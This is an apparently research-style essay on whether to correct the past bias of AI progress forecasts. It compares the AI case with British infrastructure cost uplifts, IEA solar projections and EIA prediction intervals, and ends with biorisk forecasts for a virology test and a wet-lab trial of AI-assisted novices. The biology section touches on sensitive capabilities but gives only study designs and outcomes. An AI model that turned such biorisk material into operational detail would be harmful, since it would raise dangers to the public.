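The correction improves two forecasts and worsens two, and the mean squared error rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45. It rises because subtracting a past bias helps only when the new forecasts' average error is more than half that bias, and AI Digest's average error of 0.27 was only 46% of Hypermind's 0.58. Subtracting the full 0.58 therefore left an average error of 0.31 in the opposite direction.

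An analyst in early 2025 could not have known the 46%, but the Hypermind errors already gave a reason for caution. Their average was only 1.2 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.4 needed to justify subtracting even a constant bias in full. The squared average is 0.34 and the squared standard error 0.22, so the best estimate of b² is about 0.12. If the forecasters had learned nothing since 2022, the formula for k then gives a share of 0.12/0.34, or about 35%, to subtract. That shift of 0.20 would have reduced the mean squared error to 0.35. Any correlation between Hypermind's errors would make the standard error larger and the justified shift smaller.

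Other modest corrections would have done about as well. Subtracting half the average error also gives a mean squared error of 0.35, as does subtracting the median of the four errors, 0.28, which the large miss on MATH hardly affects. Theil's regression gives 0.35 too, but its forecasts are less plausible. Its slope is only 0.32 and depends mainly on MATH, the one benchmark with a forecast below 50%. The regression would have lowered the SWE-bench Verified forecast to 78%, close to the outcome, but raised the FrontierMath forecast to 62%, about 21 points too high. Four outcomes are too few to show which of these methods is best.

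They can't show whether full subtraction works either, because small changes to the data reverse the result. Without SWE-bench Verified, full subtraction would have reduced the mean squared error from 0.46 to 0.17. With the OSWorld score of 66.3% that Epoch AI first recorded, full subtraction would have increased the error from 0.36 to 0.47.

The scale used to measure error matters just as much. Hypermind's average error was 11.6 percentage points, and adding that to AI Digest's forecasts reduces the mean squared error from 152 to 135, so subtracting the full bias appears to help. But it also raises the forecast for SWE-bench Verified to an implausible 99.6%. That forecast misses by about 19 percentage points, but by about 4 in log-odds, which would dominate the mean squared error on that scale. Analysts should therefore choose the scale before they see which one makes their correction look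 better.

The interval around a corrected forecast should reflect how little can be learned from four errors. Hypermind's errors have a standard deviation of 0.94 in log-odds. Student's t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating that figure from so few cases, and it gives an 80% interval that extends about 1.7 on either side of the corrected median. For Cybench, the interval runs from 34% to 94%. Intervals this wide contain all four outcomes, but they would be of little use to anyone planning for a particular score.

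The two sets of forecasts also differ in ways that the formulas don't account for. Hypermind's participants answered nine to eleven months before their questions resolved, and AI Digest's answered about a year before. Blanc notes that Theil's correction can be applied to each forecast horizon separately. No benchmark appears in both sets. Half of Hypermind's concerned images or video, while all of AI Digest's concerned skills useful in AI research. The respondents were also largely different people. To estimate how much forecasters had learned, an analyst would need two rounds of forecasts from the same people, on similar benchmarks and made the same length of time before the outcome.

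## Has subtracting a known bias worked in other fields?

Public works planners and energy forecasters have decades of records, and people in both fields knew for years that some errors ran mostly in one direction. The British government adds a correction to the estimated cost of its projects, and average overruns there have fallen sharply. A similar correction to American energy projections would usually have made them worse. The International Energy Agency's projections of solar power stayed too low for years after critics publicized the error.

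### Cost estimates for public works

In 2002 the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public projects from the previous 20 years and found that they had cost an average of 38% more than estimated. From 2003 the Treasury required an "optimism-bias uplift", a percentage that appraisers add to the estimated cost. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells appraisers to base this percentage on data from past or similar projects and then adjust it for the current project.

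The uplifts come from reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) turned the method into guidance for the Department for Transport. An analyst collects similar finished projects, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate, and ranks the overruns. The uplift is the overrun at the percentile that matches the risk the government will accept.

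Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reports that, of 355 rail projects, half cost at most 19% more than their base estimate and 80% cost at most 60% more. For a railway with a base estimate of £100 million, a budget of £119 million has a 50% chance of being enough, and a budget of £160 million has an 80% chance. Of the £60 million added in the larger budget, only £19 million corrects the median estimate, and the rest is a safety margin.

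Only 18 of the 355 rail projects were British. They had a median overrun of 12% and an 80th percentile of 68%, but percentiles from so few projects are unreliable. Oxford Global Projects used the worldwide figures after finding no significant difference between regions. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) warned that samples this small can fail to reveal real differences.

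### Did overruns fall?

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 British transport projects approved by the government after 2003 and finished before 2019. The average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in the Treasury's earlier review. The budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of projects stayed within them.

Park compared the British projects with 68 American projects whose planners had not used reference-class forecasting. The American budgets should have been enough 70% of the time but were enough only 53%. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% standard, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget on average and the American ones 7.7% over. The difference was statistically significant for all projects together, but not for roads alone, which made up most of the sample.

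The correction removed most of the average error, but individual projects still varied widely. The British overruns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and ranged from −58% to +176%. With 39 projects, the standard error of the average is about 6 points, so the remaining 5% average error could be chance.

Some of the improvement may also come from how Park made the comparison. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Park could not recheck the older projects because the government keeps such records for only about six years. The later sample also leaves out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning, when much of the growth occurs.

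Park also measured overruns against budgets that already included the uplift, so the overruns would shrink even if planners' own estimates were as low as ever and projects were no cheaper. Critics whom Park cites fear that planners who know their estimates will be raised may make them even lower, and that managers with generous budgets may spend money they would otherwise have saved.

Park's results suggest that planners did not fully offset the uplifts, since overruns would have stayed near 38% if they had. Planners could still have offset part of the uplifts. Checking this would require comparing their estimates before the uplift with final costs, for projects from before and after 2003. De Reyck and colleagues asked for a test of the method's predictions against actual costs since 2004, which would answer part of the question.

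The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* provides further evidence from rail, reporting that costs were on average only 7% above estimates that included both uplifts and contingencies.

Corrections also need updating. De Reyck and colleagues compared the uplifts the department was using with the average overruns in the newer data, which Oxford Global Projects measured from base costs.

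| Project type | Uplift, first business case | Average overrun | Uplift, final business case | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% | 48% | 3% | 22% |
| Rail | 66% | 56% | 4% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 66% | 55% | 6% | 28% |
| Buildings | 51% | 70% | 6% | 44% |

The uplifts for the first business case, when planners know least, have been fairly accurate. Those for the final business case look far too small, but De Reyck and colleagues think this is mostly because the two columns start from different estimates. By the final business case, planners have usually added an allowance for specific risks, and the department applies its uplift on top of that allowance. Adding the full 30% to a rail estimate that already includes one would count some of the same risks twice.

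For computer systems, the department's uplift at the first business case was 200%, but the newer data showed an average overrun of 69%. A system with a base estimate of £10 million would have received a budget of £30 million, when about £17 million would have covered the average overrun. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the 200% was out of date or had never been right.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method would work on public projects. Planners may underestimate costs out of honest optimism, or deliberately to help win funding. According to Park, Flyvbjerg expected little benefit where the underestimates were deliberate. Kahneman thought the method would work in both cases, as long as an independent body checked the estimates, because the method relies on past results rather than the planner's judgement. Park's results favour Kahneman's view. They may also explain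 why the bias lasted long enough to correct, since planners have had the same reason to estimate low for decades.

A sound uplift cannot fix a badly run project. The Department for Transport used reference-class forecasting to set the risk allowance for HS2, a high-speed railway whose northern leg the government later cancelled. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* attributes the project's problems to unclear goals and too little preparation, not to the calculation.

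### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes energy projections each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the Outlooks since 1993, in which even the scenarios with the most renewable energy projected far too little solar. pv magazine reports that the same Outlooks were largely accurate on total energy demand, so correcting all of the agency's figures for the solar bias would have made the demand projections less accurate. The XPT's forecasters overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so even "green technology" is too broad a class for one correction.

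In November 2018 the IEA's main scenario had annual solar installations falling steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Installations instead rose from roughly 100 gigawatts in 2018 to more than 500 in 2024.

In July 2020, pv magazine USA judged in *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that the International Energy Agency had begun to take solar seriously. But the agency's next forecasts for renewable power were again too low. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, found that by December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth than it had two years earlier. Part of that increase came from policies adopted after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which a forecaster in 2020 could hardly have predicted.

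The agency replies that its Outlooks are not predictions. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes one edition as saying that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". This is a fair defence of a scenario that assumes governments keep their current policies, since a change in policy doesn't make it wrong. It is less convincing when scenarios with different assumptions all err in the same direction on one technology. The defence also doesn't apply to the figures Gabbatiss examined, because the agency itself calls those forecasts.

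According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, but kept projecting that installations would stay about level. It corrected for the size of the last miss but not for the assumed growth rate that had caused it.

Adding the average past error would not have fixed this, as an invented example shows. Suppose installations grow 30% a year from 100 gigawatts and an agency always forecasts no growth. Its first five-year forecast is 100, and the outcome is 371. Its next five-year forecast is 371, and the outcome is 1,379. Adding the earlier error of 271 to the second forecast gives only 642, while multiplying that forecast by the earlier ratio of outcome to forecast, 3.71, gives the right answer. METR's time horizon also grows by repeated doubling, so forecasters should measure their errors on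 it as ratios too.

Multiplying a forecast to correct for past underestimation works only while the growth continues. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the two scenarios in the IEA's 2025 Outlook average 540 and 650 gigawatts of new solar a year to 2035. The lower figure is close to the current pace, so the IEA may be underestimating growth again. But growth may really be levelling off because power grids are struggling to absorb so much solar, and we can't tell which is true from the IEA's past errors.

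### Intervals built from past errors

The closest test of subtracting a bias uses projections from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which forecasts energy prices, production and consumption decades ahead. The EIA publishes a central projection and some alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) used the EIA's past errors to attach probabilities to its projections of 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales.

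Kaack and colleagues compared four methods. The first used the full distribution of past errors, including their bias, which moved the median away from the EIA's projection by the median past error. The second used the same errors but shifted them to keep the median at the EIA's projection. The other two put a bell curve around the projection, one with a width based on past errors and the other with a width based on how much the quantity itself had varied. They set up the methods with data from 1985 to 2002, then tested them on projections the EIA published between 2003 and 2014.

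Correcting for past bias made the central forecast worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, all except coal production and residential energy use. Using the bell curve based on past errors, without shifting it to correct for bias, gave the best probabilities for nine quantities and the best or second-best for 14. The range of the EIA's own scenarios was far too narrow, and on average only 14% of outcomes fell within it.

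Past errors were therefore useful for setting the width of the intervals but a poor guide to their centre. The EIA had greatly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s. Growth then almost stopped, and over the test period a forecast of no change was more accurate than the EIA's projections. Adjusting those projections for past bias made them even less accurate at nearly every horizon. The EIA's coal price forecasts were too high for a long period and then too low.

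Kaack and colleagues had about 30 years of projections, which they considered a very small sample. They warned that the EIA's errors were unlikely to follow a stable pattern, because the agency kept changing its models while technology, markets and regulations changed too. The test covers only one decade, in which trends changed several times. Bias correction would probably have done better in a steadier decade, but analysts rarely know in advance whether one is coming.

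### How AI forecasts differ

Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar past projects enough for a useful reference class, and it has 977 for roads. AI forecasters have nothing comparable, since even the Metaculus tournament had only 69 resolved questions, and not all of them were about benchmarks. Construction projects also provide more independent evidence than AI benchmarks do, because one railway's overrun has little effect on another's.

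A correction also assumes that the next forecast comes from much the same people and methods as the last. British departments have estimated road costs in broadly similar ways for decades, and the IEA kept its flat trend for years. In AI, the forecasters and the benchmarks change from one survey to the next, and LEAP's more stable panel dates only from 2025. In this respect, AI forecasts look more like the EIA's projections than British cost estimates. This favours using past errors to widen the intervals before using them to move the median.

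Forecasters may also react to a correction in advance. The Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook publishes the overrun curves, so any planner can look up roughly how much the department will add. A planner who wants a project approved has a reason to submit a lower estimate to offset this, which would leave the correction too small. AI forecasters who earn prizes for accuracy have no such reason to lower their forecasts. If they react at all, they are more likely to raise them, which would make the correction too large.

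British appraisers can limit this problem by asking for a base cost that excludes any allowance for risk or optimism, and then adding the uplift separately. An AI forecaster's median doesn't show any correction for past misses separately. A survey could ask forecasters whether they have made such a correction and how large it was, though some may not know.

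## Is it better to fix the causes of error than to subtract its size?

The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts went wrong mainly because the agency assumed that installations would stay level. Changing that assumption would have helped more than adding the average past error. AI forecasters have also made mistakes that can be fixed directly. They worked from old scores, extended trends badly, left out sources of progress and perhaps expected too little change overall. The design of forecasting questions and websites caused further errors. Some of these causes are much better established than others, and some made forecasts too high.

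### Out-of-date starting points

When the XPT's superforecasters first forecast scores on the MATH benchmark, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had already reached. Many of them had probably missed the news of Minerva. Their later forecasts were higher but still too low, so better information removed only part of the error.

Even a forecaster who checked the published record just before Minerva would have started too low. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Minerva, lists the previous best result as 6.9%, from GPT-2, a 2019 model. In the paper's own tests, OpenAI's newest publicly available language model scored 19.1%. The record had stayed low partly because nobody had published a result for a stronger model. Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%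 was therefore too low by mid-2022 even for a model that anyone could use, although this doesn't show what forecasters could have measured in autumn 2021.

The remedy is to run current models on the benchmark, or ask someone who has, before making a forecast. In this case a large error would have remained, because 19.1% is 31 points below Minerva's score. Google built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model that scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, with the formulas left intact, raised the score to 33.6%. Google then had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. The paper that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for this voting method dates from 2022, after Hypermind's contest had closed, so the forecasters could have allowed for some unknown improvement but couldn't have looked this one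 up.

In the AI Digest survey, fixing the starting point would have improved one forecast and probably worsened another. For several weeks, the survey gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, before its organisers updated the figure to o3's 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some people with lower forecasts had reasoned from 55%. But the median forecast of 88% was already above the outcome of 80.9%, and a higher starting point would probably have raised it further.

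The survey's revenue question also had an outdated starting figure. If respondents had expected the same growth from the correct figure, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion, which would have removed only 40% of the error.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Scores on a benchmark usually rise slowly while nearly all the tasks are too hard, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this S-curve with the equation

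score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ converts log-odds into a percentage. If capability grows steadily, the log-odds of the score rise by the same amount each year, but the number of points the score gains varies.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 7% to 20% in a year, an increase of 1.2 in log-odds, and its log-odds then keep rising by 1.2 a year. The table compares the outcomes with forecasts from a straight line through the previous two scores.

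| Year | Actual score | Straight-line forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | | |
| 2 | 20% | | |
| 3 | 45% | 33% | +12 |
| 4 | 73% | 70% | +3 |
| 5 | 90% | 101% | −11 |

The straight-line forecasts are too low at first and too high later. Adding the average error from years 3 and 4 to the forecast for year 5 would raise it from 101% to about 109%, further from the outcome. Extending the trend in log-odds gives the right answer every year, but only because the example assumes steady growth in log-odds.

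Real scores are less regular. In July 2022 Steinhardt extended the MATH record in a straight line from 6.9% in March 2021 and got 85.1% for June 2023. Extending the same trend in log-odds, which produces an S-curve, gives 88%. The outcome was 69.6%, so the S-curve would have made this forecast slightly worse. Part of the error probably came from the 6.9% record, which was out of date and made recent progress look faster than it was. Steinhardt did better by looking at older benchmarks, where progress had usually slowed after a sudden large gain. He guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%.

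An S-curve can also fit past data well and still forecast badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted one to a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, over the first 80,000 steps of training. The curve matched those results closely, but its forecast for step 1.4 million was about 11 points too high. This forecast was for one model during training, not for the best score over several years.

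The curve also needs the right floor and ceiling. On a test with four answer choices, guessing alone scores 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect. On RE-Bench, the highest possible average is about 1.82, but some AI Digest respondents forecast higher scores.

Analysts can test a curve on old benchmarks before relying on it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared methods on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, then used the one it judged best to forecast SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Such a test can reveal a poor curve, but it can't show whether a new training method will change the trend.

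### Sources of progress that forecasters left out

Another way to forecast a score is to list what might improve it and estimate the gain from each item. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt describes doing this for MATH in an hour-long exercise with his research group. One item was a better way to choose among a model's answers. The middle-sized version of Minerva scored 43% by majority vote, but its 256 attempts included a correct solution for at least 68% of problems. Better selection could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine.

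A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimated where the improvement had come from.

| Source of improvement | Gain expected in July 2022 (points) | Later estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection among answers | 8, possibly up to 25 | none that counted |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | +8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | +4 |
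| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | +5 |
| More training data overall | not listed | +2 |

The later estimates add up to 18 points, the rise Steinhardt reports, but the difference between 50.3% and 69.6% is 19.3 points.

OpenAI researchers set the new record in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. They then had it solve practice problems and trained it on its own correct solutions. They meant this step only to teach it a tidy, step-by-step format, but Steinhardt suspects that it produced the largest single gain, because a similar technique had raised scores on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

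From his list, Steinhardt predicted a gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to improve the score. The total was close to the actual rise, but several of the parts were wrong. He expected too much from better selection and more mathematical text, and too little from larger models and better reasoning. He also hadn't considered that a new system might be worse than Minerva in some respects, such as having less mathematical training. Even his later estimates are guesses, because OpenAI published few details about how it trained GPT-4.

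Lightman and colleagues did find a better way to select answers. They trained a second model to check each step of a solution and used it to pick the best attempt, which raised the score to 78.2%. This result didn't count because they had trained on 4,500 of the MATH test problems, although they measured the score on 500 others. Steinhardt's final median was 73%, so the eligibility rules determined whether he had expected too much progress or too little.

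Steinhardt's list of improvements for MMLU left out more. A model called Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%. Minerva scored 20 points higher on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, so a system that combined their strengths would score about 74.2%. The other improvements he could think of brought this to 79.2%. Extending the past trend, slowed by a quarter, gave 85%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, mostly because of its scale. The trend was about six points closer than the list, perhaps because a trend includes the effects of improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

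A list should therefore include an allowance for unknown improvements, and past trends can suggest its size. Some error will remain, because nobody knows which improvements will arrive by the deadline. Detailed reasoning can also produce forecasts that are too high. In May 2025, the writer of Epoch AI's review expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so he thought even 75% was reasonable. The best score was 40.7%, and he concluded that the difficulty levels didn't neatly separate what AI systems could and couldn't solve.

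Forecasters can also underestimate a source of progress that they include. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. They also expected algorithms to become about 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5 times. Over five years, the superforecasters' highest figures imply a combined increase of about 17-fold, while Epoch AI's lowest imply nearly 50-fold. Epoch AI's figures are estimates too, but forecasters can check spending every year, and the superforecasters' prediction for the most expensive training run had failed before its deadline.

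### Expecting little change

In geopolitics, forecasts of little change are usually right, since most governments survive the year and most feared wars don't start. Superforecasters earned their title on questions of this kind. If they brought the habit of expecting little change to the XPT, they would have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but been less wrong than experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found both patterns, though neither tests the explanation directly.

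Not all superforecasters seem to have the habit of forecasting little change. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviews Dan Mayland, who forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. Mayland started from 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed that the share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected a higher share in 2027, 7.3%, but Mayland still forecast rapid growth.

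Mayland also gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters on LEAP. His main reason was that the head of Google DeepMind had said the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland thought some other panellists might not have seen the statement. Forecasters who look cautious may be missing a piece of news, which is easier to fix than a habit of caution.

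Mayland looks for mistakes by imagining that his forecast has failed and asking why, an exercise known as a pre-mortem. On the mathematics question, he concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes this should normally raise the forecast until the two risks look equal. The interview doesn't show how much error a pre-mortem removes, and it covers only one person.

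### Websites, rules and unpublished scores

Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts is the easiest of these problems to fix, but it explains little of the bias, since Samotsvety's forecasters had no such limit and still underestimated progress on MATH.

On Cybench, forecasters had to predict what laboratories would publish as well as what their models could do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best system will be able to score 80%, but sees a 55% chance that nobody will publish a score above 50%. Her median for the published record then can't be higher than 50%. A survey could ask separately how well the best system would do and how likely a laboratory is to publish the result, so that if either answer was wrong, analysts would know which one to fix.

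Fear of scrutiny may not be the main reason for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Epoch AI inferred this fear from a few dozen written explanations, and also found that many respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. When Epoch AI considered fear of scrutiny as a reason for the low forecast on OpenAI's biological risk rating, it pointed out that companies would have had the same reason to hold back on the other ratings.

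The rules for settling a question can hide a capability altogether. Mayland gave only a 2% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would count as solved by 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a proof. If the proof that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 is correct, his 2% will still score well, but anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

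### Repairing the method or correcting the result

A repaired method can adapt when conditions change. Once a survey shows forecasters the latest scores, the error from old scores disappears. An analyst who still adds last year's average error will be correcting for a problem that no longer exists. Analysts can also test many repairs, for example by applying a new curve to old benchmarks, using only the data available at the time, and checking whether it would have produced better forecasts.

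But people usually diagnose errors after they know the outcome, when it is easy to find a plausible cause. AI Digest's respondents had good reasons to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI still thinks those reasons were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score wasn't closer to 90%. Changing the forecasters' reasoning because of that miss might remove arguments that will be correct next time. Subtracting the average error avoids this risk because it doesn't require a diagnosis, though it does assume that the unknown cause will persist.

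It makes sense to fix the causes that can be checked, measure the error that remains, and correct only for that. Suppose a panel's old forecasts were too low by an average of 10 points, and up-to-date starting scores would have raised them by 4. If the new survey shows the panel current scores, the remaining past bias is 6 points, and any correction should add only part of that 6. The 4 is hard to estimate for human forecasts. An analyst can rerun a formula on old data, but can't rerun a panel whose members now know the outcome, so a reliable estimate has to wait for the next round of results.

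### Correcting twice

Forecasters who know about past misses may already have raised their estimates, and someone who then adds the average past error corrects the same mistake again. This could easily happen with Steinhardt's MATH forecast. His list of improvements and his slowed-down trend both gave about 71%. He thought there was a 12% chance of no significant progress, which was a reason to go lower, but he also noted that he had underestimated progress before and "should potentially adjust upwards". He weighed all this and settled on 71%.

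He then saw that the median on Metaculus was 74% and raised his own to 73%. The outcome was 69.6%, about 3 points lower. Adding Hypermind's average error from 2022, 0.58 in log-odds, to his forecast would have raised it to 83%, more than 13 points too high.

The move from 71% to 73% may have been a second correction. If Metaculus's forecasters had also raised their estimates because of the 2022 miss, Steinhardt adjusted once for his own past errors and again by moving toward their forecast. Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% for the same date, with the middle half of the forecast between 70.7% and 79.5%, and the outcome was just below that range. One result isn't enough to establish that the crowd overcorrected, but the crowd did expect too much progress on MATH a year after results had far exceeded forecasts.

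Steinhardt published more of his reasoning than most forecasters do, but his notes don't show how many points he added for past underestimation. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the old bias is left to correct.

### Recording the adjustment separately

Forecasters can prevent much of this confusion by writing down each step. An invented forecast might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
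|---|---|
| Latest score, and when the forecaster checked it | 55%, 3 January |
| Forecast from a fixed rule, such as a log-odds trend | 68% |
| Reasons to depart from the rule, with their sizes | new training method, +3; less interest from laboratories, −1 |
| Forecast before any allowance for past misses | 70% |
| Adjustment for past misses | +4 |
| Adjustment toward other people's forecasts | +1 |
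| Final forecast | 75% |

If the outcome is 79%, the unadjusted forecast was 9 points too low and the final one 4 points too low. The 9-point error belongs in the record used to estimate the forecaster's bias, and the smaller final error shows that the adjustments helped. The forecaster can also check the reasons for the adjustments. If no laboratory used the new training method, the forecaster was wrong to add 3 points for it, even though the forecast needed to be higher.

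Recording only the final forecasts can make a bias come back. Suppose a panel's own estimates are always 10 points too low, and an analyst adds 10 points each year. The final forecasts are then correct. A new analyst who sees only that record will conclude that the bias has gone, stop adding the 10 points, and publish forecasts 10 points too low.

The forecast before any allowance for past misses is the hardest number to get. Someone who remembers the MATH result can't be sure what they would have predicted without it, and may underestimate how much it affected them. A forecast from a fixed rule helps because, if someone chose the rule in advance, the forecaster's memory doesn't affect it. If a panel used to forecast 2 points above the rule and now forecasts 8 points above it, its members have probably changed how they forecast, whether or not they remember adjusting. They might have good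 new reasons for the extra 6 points, so an analyst should ask about those before treating the change as a correction for past errors.

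## Is the bias the same for test questions and for work in the real world?

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI were about tests that an AI system takes alone. In biology, forecasters have predicted the results of both such a test and a trial in which people used AI in a laboratory. AI matched top virologists on the test at least five years earlier than forecasters expected, but in the trial it helped novices much less than predicted. Raising the laboratory forecasts to correct for the underestimation on tests would therefore have made them worse.

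### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed it to measure practical skill that people rarely get from textbooks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took.

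*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. They answered in the months before April 2025. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% of them had a doctorate.

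In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

Some of this error was about current AI capabilities rather than future progress. SecureBio published the test in April 2025, so the respondents probably had no published scores to start from. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and some respondents may have predicted a long wait for something a model could already do.

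The survey covered thirteen capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI has probably reached a second one early, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. As with LEAP's early results, the first forecasts to be proven wrong were bound to be underestimates. Both early capabilities also involve answering questions, while the survey included others such as AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which depends on what people can do in a laboratory.

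### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and tested them in a laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the newest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off.

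Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, which cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone.

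The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table shows the median predictions reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
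| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. With groups this small, the differences between them are not statistically significant.

The median forecast for the participants with language models had an error of −1.91 in log-odds, almost exactly as large as Hypermind's error on MATH in 2022 (+1.94) but in the opposite direction. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the −1.91 error, because if the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

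The forecasters also overestimated the novices who had no AI, with an error of −0.66. That error could be due to chance, since a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If it is real, about a third of the larger error came from overestimating novices in general, and the rest from overestimating how much language models would help them.

The trial leaves a lot of doubt about the size of that help. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could still have doubled the rate, as the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with language models and 19% without, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

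Other results from the trial look better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.35. The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is barely inside that interval.

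The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but their ratio of 1.3 matches the pooled estimate. They seem to have misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI, perhaps because they rarely see someone attempt these procedures without a teacher.

### What forecasters expect from a repeat

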